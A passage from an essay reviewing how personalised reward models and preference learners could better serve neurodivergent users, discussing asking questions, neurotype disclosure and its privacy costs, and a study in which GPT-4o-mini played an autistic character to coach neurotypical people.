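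*PAFO* (2026) found a similar pattern in existing personalised reward models, which worked less well for users when the training data contained few people like them. Its method trains separate models for different groups, then uses them to train a single model. On two datasets, this raised accuracy for minority groups without lowering it for the majority, but it can't help a group that is missing from the data.

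A brief search found no personalised reward models tested with neurodivergent users. Many tests of personalised reward models don't involve real users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, uses three benchmarks. Two use the invented users from Poddar and colleagues' work, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) did use real people, 1,287 of them with about six conversations each, and kept half of them out of the main training to see how well the method adapted to new users. But an average over those new users would hide a few whom the method served badly. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) says that benchmarks in the field have too little variety of preferences and no agreed way to test how well a method carries over to new users.

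### Asking

When a person's silence is misleading, the simplest remedy is to ask them what they want. Suppose someone says yes to an evening out nine times in ten when they want it and one time in ten when they don't. A single yes then raises a learner's estimate that they want to go out from 50 to 90 per cent. Observing hundreds of evenings at home could not do this unless the learner had a model of the person's inertia.

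Kirk notes that what people say often conflicts with what they do, especially over how sociable they want AI systems to be. It isn't always clear which to believe. When someone has severe inertia, what they say is usually a better guide to what they want than what they do. But if someone masks, neither may show what they want, because people also say things like "I'd love to come" to fit in.

Systems that ask questions may still rely on a behaviour model to choose which questions to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks for explanations about particular features of a task. One sign it uses to judge whether a person cared about a feature is how much that feature varied across their demonstrations. It compares this variation with that of simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who very precisely control the features they care about. A person with unsteady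 hands could care a great deal about keeping a cup level and still look indifferent to it.

The form of a question also affects how well people can answer it. Open questions made one autistic ChatGPT user's mind go blank, and people with alexithymia may be unable to say how something makes them feel. A choice between two concrete options might work better for both. Repeating a question helps if the errors are random. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, five matching answers raise the probability that they are correct from 50 to 88 per cent. But someone who says "fine" out of habit will say it all five times, and the learner will become more confident without good reason.

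Written instructions let people explain themselves once, at their own pace. In NDBench, an instruction not to encourage masking changed the models' advice, while a description of the user's neurotype barely did. An instruction can also supply the behaviour model directly, for example "If I don't reply, I'm still thinking." A learner could then treat silence as equally likely whether or not the person wants what is on offer, so silence wouldn't change its estimate of what they want.

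This option is hardest to use for people who neither speak nor write. Some point at pictures, sign or hand over objects, and a learner could treat these as choices. But pointing can itself be hard to start. In a case study cited by Buckle and colleagues, an autistic girl seemed to be trying to squeeze a grip while her muscles were inactive. A learner would therefore do better to record a missing response as missing than as a no. It could also swap the positions of the options, to check that the person isn't simply choosing whatever is on the left, and always include a way to refuse both. If a carer interprets the response, the learner relies on the carer's assumptions, which may be much better than its own but aren't the person's own account. These are only suggestions, because none of the preference-learning experiments described here included anyone who neither speaks nor writes.

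Asking may be most useful when combined with watching. After tasks with a known reward, the next best are those where the person has said what they want. If someone says on 20 evenings that they would like to go out, and goes out on five of them, a learner has direct evidence of how often they get stuck. Twenty evenings would give only a rough estimate, but the learner needs to estimate just one number, not the whole planning process that Shah and colleagues tried to learn. That number could then help it interpret evenings when nobody asked.

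### Declaring a neurotype

A system could also ask users whether they are autistic or have ADHD, and start from what it knows about people who say yes. Take the earlier example of hedged and direct answers, and suppose that 30 per cent of autistic users prefer direct ones. (The figure is invented.) The table shows what happens after eight comparisons:

| | System doesn't know the user is autistic | System knows |
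|---|---|---|
| Prefer direct answers and get them | 26% | 81% |
| Prefer hedged answers but get direct ones | 0.1% | 6% |

Among 100 autistic users, the system would now correctly identify 24 of the 30 who prefer direct answers, up from about eight, but it would misidentify about four of the 70 who prefer hedged ones. That seems a worthwhile trade-off, and it doesn't require treating all autistic people as alike. The system still starts by giving every autistic user hedged answers, because most of them prefer those, but it now switches to direct answers on less evidence.

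The trade-off depends on the 30 per cent figure being right. If a developer believed that 90 per cent of autistic users preferred direct answers, the system would start all of them on direct answers, and after eight comparisons it would still misread 45 per cent of those who prefer hedged ones. Language models already seem to make this sort of mistake when they steer users who disclose autism away from parties. If tastes vary as much among autistic people as Cahalan and colleagues found, knowing that someone is autistic will often reveal little about what they like. It might be more useful as a reason to be less confident in any starting guess.

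Disclosure also has drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure. A diagnosis is sensitive health information, and a user may not know who else will see it or what they will do with it. People who mask because they fear stigma may be the least willing to declare a neurotype, although their behaviour may mislead a learner most. Others have no diagnosis or don't know that they are neurodivergent.

Poddar and colleagues' approach needs only a user's comparisons, so people don't have to disclose personal details. But their encoder sorted the invented users into visible clusters. If neurotype affected real users' choices strongly enough, placing someone in a cluster could amount to guessing a diagnosis they had never disclosed. Kim and colleagues warn against a similar misuse of their planning measures, which they say are not fit for diagnosis or screening.

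Developers could avoid some of these problems by asking people about their behaviour instead of a label. "Do you often need extra time to answer?" is less intrusive than "Are you autistic?" and more useful to a system that has to interpret a pause. Asking about behaviour would also help a shy neurotypical guest.

### Helping the other person adapt

All of these remedies try to make a machine better at interpreting the neurodivergent person. *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) instead used a machine to help neurotypical people interpret that person. Thirty neurotypical adults held a text conversation with Alex, an autistic character played by GPT-4o-mini. In the scenario, Alex expects pizza every Friday, and the participant has just come home with Thai food.

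Half of the participants had only the conversation. The rest also saw a bar showing Alex's stress. When one of their messages raised Alex's stress, the system explained what Alex might be experiencing and suggested how to respond.

Participants rated two statements on a scale from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation. The first statement was that communication would mostly go smoothly if autistic people adapted to the usual social rules. Agreement fell by an average of 0.63 points in the coached group and rose by an average of 0.30 in the group without coaching, a significant difference. The rise suggests that having a difficult conversation without help can make people more likely to blame the autistic person.

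Coached participants also finished in a median of eight turns, compared with 11 in the other group. Tang and colleagues call this 37 per cent fewer, but a fall from 11 to eight is 27 per cent. Alex's final stress level was about the same in both groups.

The bigger problem is that no autistic person took part in the conversations. GPT-4o-mini wrote Alex's lines, and the stress score came from its classification of the participant's messages. Two human raters broadly agreed with the scores on 15 scripted conversations, but that shows only that the scores were similar to observers' judgements of what would upset Alex. Participants may have learned to understand GPT-4o-mini's portrayal of an autistic person. Tang and colleagues say that involving autistic collaborators will be critical in future work, and that they don't know whether the change in attitudes lasts or carries over to real conversations.

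Coaching of this kind could still be valuable because it doesn't leave all the adapting to the autistic person. It would be more convincing if the explanations came from the autistic person themselves. An autistic employee could write down what their silences usually mean, and the system could show this to a manager when the employee goes silent. The manager could then ask again later, as the host should have done about the tea.
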